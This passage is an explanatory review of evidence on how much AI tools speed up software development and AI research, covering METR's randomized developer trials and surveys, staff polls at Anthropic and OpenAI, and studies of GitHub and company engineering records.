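Becker and colleagues also had early evidence about agents working alone on tasks from some of the same projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for a task, but it usually left out important documentation, broke the project's formatting rules, or omitted key tests. An automated check of the core function alone might have passed this work, but the project's reviewers would have sent it back. Someone still had to finish it, though better models could plausibly do that too.

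### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part again, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied over 800 tasks from 143 codebases. The basic design was the same, with developers describing each task before random assignment determined whether they could use AI.

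| Trial and group | Change in time when people could use AI | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The estimates for the returning developers went from a loss of time to a large saving within a year. However, both of the later intervals include zero, and the returning group includes only the ten of sixteen developers who were willing to take part again. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, and calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

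The developers had come to rely on AI. By late 2025 many of them used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task, and a growing share did not want to do half of their work without such help. Some refused to take part. One of the original developers, when asked to return, wanted to help but answered, "I'm torn", because they liked using AI so much. Because a coin flip decided when developers could use AI, those who expected the most from it had the most reason to decline, so the trial probably lost many of the people whom AI helped most.

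Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves a tenth of the time on six of them and three quarters on the other four. With AI, all ten take 12.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 36%. If she submits only the first six to the trial, it will record a saving of 10%. Randomising more carefully or collecting more tasks of the same kind would not correct this.

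Random assignment can't correct this selection, because it happens before the tasks are assigned and randomizing only makes the comparison fair among tasks already in the trial. In effect, the trial measured the benefit of AI on work that people were still content to do without it.

More tasks dropped out after they were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks, so that developer has no times without AI to compare. If developers working without AI give up on the long tasks and finish the short ones, the average time without AI comes out too low, and so does the estimate of how much time AI saves.

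Lower pay probably made all of this worse. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150, and a developer who would do tedious coding by hand at the old rate may not do it at the new one. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. The change in pay also weakens the comparison with early 2025, even for the people who took part in both trials.

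Agents also made working time hard to record. Suppose a developer spends five minutes describing a task to an agent, works on something else for 55 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task would have taken her an hour by hand. AI made her 17% slower if she reports the 70 minutes from start to finish, but saved 75% of her time if she reports only the 15 minutes she spent on the task. Both figures are defensible, though the 15 minutes are closer to the human labour involved. A trial's result has no clear meaning if some developers report one and some the other. METR considers its time records unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

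Some developers also said that with AI they wrote more or fewer tests and documents, for example, or code of different quality. Some had moved towards tasks that agents do well, so time saved no longer corresponded to value gained. METR's later survey tried to capture this difference by asking about each separately. None of these trials tested whether the developers understood the code they submitted, but other experiments do.

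METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, because refusals and withheld tasks both remove cases in which AI would have helped a great deal. The results do not show how much higher the true figure is.

### What the remaining data can reveal

One way to judge the size of the bias is to check how much AI's effect varied among the tasks and developers that stayed in the trial. If AI helped all of them about equally, the missing ones might not be so different either. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the published data. It first pools all the developers and finds that AI saved 6% of the time.

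TFD then separates the tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. AI saved 12% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though it helped much less than an expected saving of an hour would suggest. The gap between the two figures is on the high side, because TFD tried several cut-offs and deliberately chose one that made it large. The analysis also gives no margins of error.

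The largest estimated saving for any individual developer is 25%. The estimates come from a statistical model that pulls each developer's estimate towards the average. This is sensible when each developer has done only a handful of tasks, because a few lucky results could otherwise make someone look exceptional. But if a few developers really saved far more than 25%, the model would tend to understate their gains.

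TFD uses these figures to make a rough correction for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks are missing, and that AI would have saved about 7 percentage points more time on them than on the rest. This raises the average developer's time saving from 6% or 7% to about 10%. It also assumes that half of the developers are missing and that they resemble the one with the largest gain, who would save about 28% after the same adjustment. The average of the two groups is about 20%, or a task speed-up of 1.25. TFD's assumptions favour a large gain, and it does not present the result as a best guess.

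Even so, the true saving could be much higher. One participant told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a saving of 90%, which is far above anything in the recorded data. If half of all work, measured by the time it takes by hand, were like this and AI saved 6% on the other half, the overall saving would be 48%. Reanalyzing the data can't settle whether the true saving is 20% or 48%, because the answer depends on tasks that nobody recorded. The participant's figures could also be wrong, since the first trial showed that such estimates can be.

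### The disappearing baseline

Making people take part would not fully solve the problem. *Cyborg evals*, a post about how to time human work, argues that most software engineers now depend on AI so heavily that they are slower without it than engineers were before AI tools existed. Its example is a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20. One developer in the late-2025 trial similarly compared coding by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

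This bias makes AI look more useful, whereas withheld tasks make it look less useful. Suppose the 8-hour task takes 4 hours with AI. The task speed-up is 2 compared with a programmer in 2024, but 5 compared with the same programmer today, working by hand and out of practice. The speed-up of 5 shows what would happen if the AI tools stopped working tomorrow, while the speed-up of 2 shows how much faster software work is than it was before AI.

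METR lists several ways to change the experiment. Shorter and more intense trials with better pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while. Researchers could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant either always has AI or never does. Nobody could then withhold a task to avoid the risk of having to do it without AI, but even more people might refuse to join. Such a trial would also need many more participants, because each person's work with AI could no longer be compared with their own work without it.

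Another option is to give everyone the same task. Participants then can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and the researchers can decide in advance what counts as a finished result. But the work is less realistic, as it was in the early experiments with the web server. Participants also can't draw on years of knowledge of a codebase, and that knowledge was one reason AI slowed developers down in the first trial.

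*Cyborg uplift studies* proposes a way to measure the speedup without having anyone do the tasks by hand. Researchers would estimate once how long each task would take a person without AI, then time people doing it with the latest tools each time a new model comes out. A simple JavaScript interpreter, for example, might take 80 hours by hand. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, every round would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

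The 80 hours would still be an estimate, and any error in it would carry over into the speed-up. If the task would really have taken 40 hours, a person who finishes it in one hour is 40 times faster, not 80. But the error doesn't affect comparisons between models. If people take one hour with one model and half an hour with the next, the newer model makes them twice as fast, whatever the right estimate is.

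### From software work to research

All of these results concern software development. An experiment on scientists at work would measure more directly how much AI speeds up research, but a large one reported in late 2024 cannot be relied on. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which journalists and economists quoted widely, reported that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials once they had an AI tool. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The 44% figure and later estimates that rely on it are therefore not evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

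METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published at the end of November 2026, describes a small pilot experiment on an AI research task. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data, run faster.

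Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot was mainly meant to test the method, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full papers.

The method avoids most of the problems that arose in late 2025. Participants don't have to give up AI, so enthusiasts have little reason to stay away, and it doesn't matter how well people can still code by hand. Participants also don't choose their task. The researchers count hours of active human work, which is clearer than asking people to recall how long a task took when they were also doing other things. Because the goal is a shorter running time, a computer can measure each person's performance.

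However, the comparison doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 3 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 made them about 5.4 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot's result is consistent with both. If researchers repeated the pilot with each new model, they could multiply the speedups from one model to the next to see how fast uplift is growing. Two successive speedups of 1.8, for example, would make people 3.24 times as fast as they were with the first model.

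Some forecasts depend on the step between models, meaning how much more researchers achieve with a newer model than with an older one. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% gain in research effort per index point. Testing whether AI has reached it requires the size of the step and the number of index points between the two models, but not a comparison with no AI. If all research had gained as much as this one task, a 1.8-fold step would reach the threshold for two models up to about four points apart.

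But other research has probably gained less. The task was well specified, somebody had already decided that the script was worth speeding up, and both models could try a change, run the script and check at once whether it was faster. The researcher with the easy and hard texts has to choose her question and later work out whether the 1% is real, and a gain in speed is useful only if she does both. The pilot measures only the work between those two steps.

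The measured speedup also depends on the level of performance at which the groups are compared. Suppose people using the older model cut a program's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in their first four hours, but only to 47 in the next four, because the easy improvements are gone. If people using the newer model reach 47 minutes after 4.4 hours instead of eight, they count as 1.8 times as fast, even though the two groups may have been only two or three minutes of running time apart at the four-hour mark. A ratio of hours can also understate the difference, if people using the newer model find an improvement that those using the older one would never find, however long they worked.

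A larger version of the experiment could use several tasks and report the whole curve of results over time instead of one crossing point. Some tasks should be ones a program can't grade, such as deciding which of five surprising results deserves a follow-up. Expert judges would have to score these without knowing which model each participant had used, which is slower and more expensive than timing a script. If the step from one model to the next were 1.8 on the tasks a program can grade and close to 1 on the others, that would be direct evidence that human judgement was holding research back.

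## What technical workers say about their own gains

Experiments that measure how AI affects the speed of work need people who will do some tasks without it, and by late 2025 such people had become hard to find. Surveys avoid this problem because respondents only have to imagine working without AI. But their estimates can be inaccurate. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points.

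### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years but had used agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

METR found most of its survey participants through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, the social network X, and its staff's professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed answered, but the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than their colleagues, or use it in unusual ways, so the results may not hold for technical workers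 in general.

METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer people's tasks would take without AI, and three about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For the first value question, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The third was about the fraction of the value of their work, and METR worded it so that someone who answered "two months" to the first value question should answer "half".

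These are hard questions. The researcher with the easy and hard texts would have to imagine a month in which she wrote the sorting program by hand, and guess whether she would still have tested three ideas or only one. The speed question is easier, since she only has to guess how long last month's tasks would have taken without AI, including the dashboard she would never have built by hand.

The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median speed-up was 3 times. This gap between value and speed-up is slightly wider than in METR's example of documents and code changes, where the figures were 2.24 and 3. METR had expected an even wider gap because it thought many people would have switched to very different work.

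METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents remember this multiple growing by about half in one year and expect it to grow by a quarter in the next.

The developers in METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, believed in a gain of about the same size. They were wrong, so their agreement with the survey doesn't support its figure of 1.3. The figure may still be right for the survey's respondents, who were different people doing different work.

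### How far the answers hold together

METR asked about value in several ways, partly to see whether the answers agreed. The answers were moderately correlated, but the months and fraction questions gave clearly different results, although METR had meant them to be equivalent. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people who share a job have to coordinate, but it was not clearly higher. People may just have a rough sense that AI helps a lot and turn it into whatever kind of number they are asked for.

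METR then gave each response points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more months of experience with agents than with language models of any kind, or reporting a gain in value but a loss of speed. It removed the 10 worst of the original 359 responses. About a third had no suspicious answers. Most of the main results stay the same with a stricter or looser cut-off, though the median speed-up of 3 is more sensitive to it. These checks identify careless respondents but not people who give the same wrong estimate every time.

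METR therefore looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work that two of them had made with AI, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. Two others described feats that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases, although the check was informal, the people doing it had reasons to be sceptical, and valuable work isn't always public.

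METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know the result of the first trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff's answers are more accurate, which would mean that most other people's answers are too high.

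People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may have learned to get more out of it, but people who believe a tool helps them will also use it more.

### From 4 times to 12 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions and published some of the results in system cards, which describe its tests of new models. Fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the first version of Claude Mythos, in March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff estimated their gain at about 4 times, at least double the gain in the value of their work that METR's respondents reported in the same months.

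By October the estimates were much higher. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews that METR drew on for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the review.

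It is not clear what the staff were estimating. The Indian Express writes that they felt 12 times as productive, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes them as working up to 12 times faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already responded to the spring figure with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which urged Anthropic to define the quantity more precisely. It also suggested that a third party should question employees, managers and leaders, and that Anthropic could drop the survey from its system cards if it thought the answers showed little.

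METR guesses that Anthropic's staff estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would take without it. That would measure the speed-up on the new mix of work, not the gain in value, and the two can differ widely. In the Cobb-Douglas example, coding took up half of the old week and AI helps only with code. If the new week's tasks would take 12 times as long without AI, then AI must have made coding 23 times faster, and the week's work is worth 4.8 times as much. Greenblatt's rule then converts researcher uplift into an overall research speed-up with no extra compute.

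| Staff estimate | Overall speed-up if staff meant value | Value uplift if staff meant speed | Overall speed-up if staff meant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 times | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the period before October 2025, when AI already gave some help. The figures in the last column are closer to this estimate than those in the second column. The calculation can't show what staff had in mind, but it shows that they could sincerely answer 12 even if the gain in research was much smaller.

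According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person is not the same as speeding up a company. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found the surveys and interviews compatible with AI doubling the pace of progress, but called them "challenging to interpret".

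The error in these estimates probably grew as the figure rose from 4 to 12, so comparing the two numbers would not cancel it out. As people hand over more work to agents, they have less recent experience of working without them and spend more of their week on tasks they would never have done by hand. The October figure also covers only users of the most capable model, who may gain more than their colleagues.

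### A staff survey as evidence of safety

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that a model was safe. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The model scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer reveal its limits, and the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR criticised this in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

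The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at zero, although only the second view would support a claim of very low risk.

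Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

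METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received of these conversations. But it thought people might find it harder to give a worrying answer to a colleague than on a form, and Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and first line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a stricter safety level applied. The heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

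All of this would lead staff to understate what AI can do, but the developers in METR's trial overstated how much it helped them. Staff surveys can therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on how the questions are worded and what the company will do with the answers.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. It had run its own tests on the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. METR also pointed out that AI might speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. A question about full replacement would not measure that speedup.

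### What people would give up to keep AI

Surveys can also ask people what they would trade for AI, so that they don't have to estimate a multiple. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had a language model guess each salary from the person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employees would also be paying for something that mostly benefits their employer.

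*Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's resources they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The Russian site iXBT reports that 101 people responded, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

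If a team of ten would give up at most 40% of its headcount for agents, then it values six people with agents as much as ten people without them. Agents would then multiply each person's labour by 10/6, or about 1.67.

The answer about compute also implies an uplift, but only given an assumption about how labour and compute combine. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, losing 30% of compute slows progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former pace, and a researcher uplift of 1.34 would offset that. If the labour exponent were one third, as the data on training costs suggest, the uplift would have to be 2.04. The two median answers imply the same uplift if the labour exponent is about 0.41, between these two estimates.

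These trades imply a researcher uplift of roughly 1.3 to 2, far below the 12 from Anthropic's polls. The two companies' staff use different models and may do different work, but much of the difference probably comes from how the companies asked. People can easily say that AI makes them 12 times as productive, but if they meant a gain in value, the same arithmetic implies that they should be willing to give up eleven of every twelve colleagues to keep AI.

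However, a trade measures how much people want to keep their agents, which depends on more than research output. The answer changes with what they imagine using instead, which could be last year's agents or no AI at all. A team that has organised its projects around agents might need weeks to adjust to losing them, so it would value them more over three months than in the long run. People may also picture losing their least productive colleagues. If the four who leave had done only 20% of the team's work, the implied uplift falls from 1.67 to 1.25. Others may refuse to trade colleagues for software for reasons unrelated to output, which would make the figure too low.

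The choice was also hypothetical, as Infobae notes in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The article reports another OpenAI comparison, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. If such an engineer added as much as the researcher's own labour, the gain over the 2024 model would be a factor of 2 or more. But the engineer would probably add less, because the researcher would have to spend time explaining the work. The result also doesn't show how strongly the researchers preferred the newest model.

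### Better ways to ask

The main objection to surveys is that people can't observe how their week would have gone without AI. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and people may misjudge in the same direction. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments, and that its own first trial is the only study it knows of that compared the two in the same people. Better tools may explain part of the difference, since most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later.

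Surveys are still useful because experiments are expensive, and benchmarks, though easy to repeat, mostly cover tasks that take little effort to grade. Surveys cost little, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies, where outsiders can rarely run experiments. They can also include open questions, such as where AI has helped most, and METR relied partly on answers to such questions when it judged the seven claims of tenfold gains.

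METR's main advice to companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research is to define the question carefully and ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, about employees' gains. They can't observe how a week would have gone without AI either, but they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost, and METR expects them to be less biased than people judging their own work. For surveys like the one Anthropic used in its risk report, METR suggests a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also suggests that Anthropic describe how long each participant had used the model.

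METR would also shorten its own survey, since many respondents complained of fatigue, and make the trades real by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month. People who might lose the tools have a reason to think about what they are worth. METR would also ask employers what they would accept in exchange for their staff's access, and ask workers the same question about other tools, such as the internet or a calendar. If people would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar, the figure for AI would mean very little.

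METR also hopes to survey the same people again. In March 2027, those who forecast a gain of 2.5 times can report the gain they think they have, and METR can compare the two. Agreement wouldn't prove that the gain is real, but people may forecast more carefully if they expect to be checked. METR would also like the major AI companies to ask their staff the same questions. If Anthropic's staff answered the months question, their estimates could be compared directly with the 1.4 to 2 times that workers elsewhere reported.

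## Records of software work, from code written to software released

Software developers' tools log every change to the code. Researchers can use these records to trace a gain from the code someone writes to the software other people use. The records cover far more people than any trial, and they don't depend on what people remember, as surveys do, or on what people agree to do, as experiments do.

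In most projects, a developer changes lines in one or more files and saves the changes together as a commit. She then puts one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. Colleagues review it, sometimes ask for corrections, and merge it. From time to time someone packages the code as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

### How the gain shrinks on GitHub

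Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and hand back a pull request. The data come from public projects, so they describe general software work, not research. The version of the paper dated 27 May 2026 gives these effects for weeks 21 to 30 after a developer adopted a tool:

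| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3 |

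The last column adds up the three effects, but nobody followed a single group of developers from no tools to all three. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the other figures come from 2025. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves.

Published accounts of the paper quote different figures. MIT Sloan gives the total effects, with coding activity up by as much as 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The paper's conclusion gives the effect of interactive agents alone, which is 741% more code and 20% more releases. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) gives a sample of over 500,000 developers, which may refer to a later version of the paper.

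Developers tend to adopt a tool at the start of a busy stretch, so a before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

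They also ran the comparison on two tools without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features were busier for a few weeks but had no lasting gain. Those who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, settled at 23% more commits. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that a busy stretch could add to their estimates. That is small next to 109% but would matter more for releases, where the whole effect of interactive agents is 20%. However, the tools without AI had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every step.

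The percentages average each developer's own gain, so they can be much larger than the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In these data, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who produce most of the code.

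The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only the minority of people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and it varies widely by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. The effect also grew gradually, as expected if releases come some time after the code, so 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.

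Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same during the period. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect grew more because of better models than because of practice.

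The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. It uses confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Demirer and colleagues state that at least one of them has disclosed potentially relevant relationships.

### How far extra code can replace human effort

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues apply the CES formula at every step. The two inputs are what arrives from the step before and the effort people put in at this one. They estimate the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later step must have come from there. The best fit is an elasticity of 0.25. If G is the multiple at one step, the multiple at the next is

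[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. From that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured), 1.30 times as many commits (1.36), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10). Even if the same developers could produce unlimited code, the formula would still give only 1.09 times as many releases, so on this model autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that writing code faster can bring.

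Interactive agents raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from their effect on code alone, and autonomous agents did the same for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at these later steps, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer, and that the bottleneck is moving towards release as tools improve.

The elasticity of 0.25 is below the minimum of 0.5 that Kwa argues for at Anthropic, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. Kwa lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful, whereas this model holds human effort at the later steps fixed. If developers spent less time on releases because they were enjoying the new tools, that choice would appear in the estimate as a limit on what code can replace. Wordy code may also exaggerate the steepest drop, from 228% more lines to 51%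 more files, because it would inflate the line count most. But it can't explain why commits rose by 36% and releases by only 10%. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

They also looked at whether people use the extra software. About 100,000 new apps reached Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps on the Google Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months stayed flat or fell in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

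The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention for apps than before. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first concerns the people who make software. The agents were also little more than a year old when the data ended, so use of the apps may still catch up.

### Inside companies

Public projects include many hobbyists who work unsupervised. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied companies instead, using records from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for tracking engineering work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the records cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared each company before and after it introduced AI tools.

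After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which staff completed tasks and whole features, as recorded in project-tracking systems such as Jira, did not change by a statistically significant amount. The tasks did not become larger or more complex either, so the extra code did not go into more ambitious features. A modest rise in completed work could still have gone undetected.

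TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. (The article's summary mistakenly gives 49% as the rise in comments per request, which was 35%.) The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, and the proportion of employees who review code grew by 14%. Most companies had some form of AI review by March 2026, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the comments.

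Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. The returned requests and the extra reviewers are better evidence for this than the longer wait, because they use up hours that staff could have spent finishing other work. The longer wait does not establish a bottleneck by itself. As long as the queue isn't still growing, a team that merges every change after ten days finishes as many changes a month as one that merges them after seven. It has more changes open at once, about 1.8 times as many if both the number of requests and the wait rose as reported.

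An earlier version of the study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and also found no significant rise in features. When Jellyfish presented it, the company listed other possible reasons. Teams may be waiting for decisions about what to build, or they may use the time saved for tests and old defects, which don't count as features. Many companies also use AI for low-risk work such as bug backlogs. Pull requests were moving through review faster in that version, so the longer wait for review may have come with agents. Jellyfish sells tools to measure such problems, but its list is a fair reminder that review is only one of the human steps between writing code and finishing a feature.

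The seventeenfold rise in code on GitHub is far larger than the 30% rise, but the two studies measured different groups. Demirer and colleagues measured individuals known to have adopted a tool, and gave a hobbyist who went from ten lines to a thousand as much weight as a full-time engineer. Chen and Stratton measured whole companies, in which some staff barely use agents. In both studies, finished software increased much less than code did.

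*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied a single company with a mandate to double output, where merged work per developer roughly doubled. This is close to the 2.5-fold rise among GitHub's adopters but far more than the 23% rise in pull requests across Chen and Stratton's companies. The mandate is one likely reason for the difference, because a company with such a goal can require everyone to use the tools and can reorganize work around them, while the average company in the Harvard data had only made agents available. The result may also reflect the company's particular managers and staff.

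The choice of measure matters at least as much. Merged work is in the middle of the chain, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains, and it can double while releases rise only a little. Developers with a target to meet can also split the same work into more pieces. When Jellyfish tested AI code review on 18 of its own engineers, their pull requests more than doubled. The company says they had not written more code but had started to ship it differently, and it warns that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity. He's company may well have gained a great deal, but a count of merged changes can't show how much of the doubling reached its customers.

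Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person is a count of lines. On GitHub, that measure rose the most but carried over least to released software. In a June 2026 talk reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code and tests rarely does.

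### Estimating the hours behind the code

Counts of lines of code or pull requests don't measure how hard each change was. Another method is to have a language model estimate how long each finished piece of work would have taken an engineer without AI.

Epoch AI estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to produce by hand each of 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models each made an estimate from the pull request's description and a sample of its changes. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided it among the days on which the author made commits, and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each working day.

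| Quarter | Days with work worth at least 12 hours | Days with work worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

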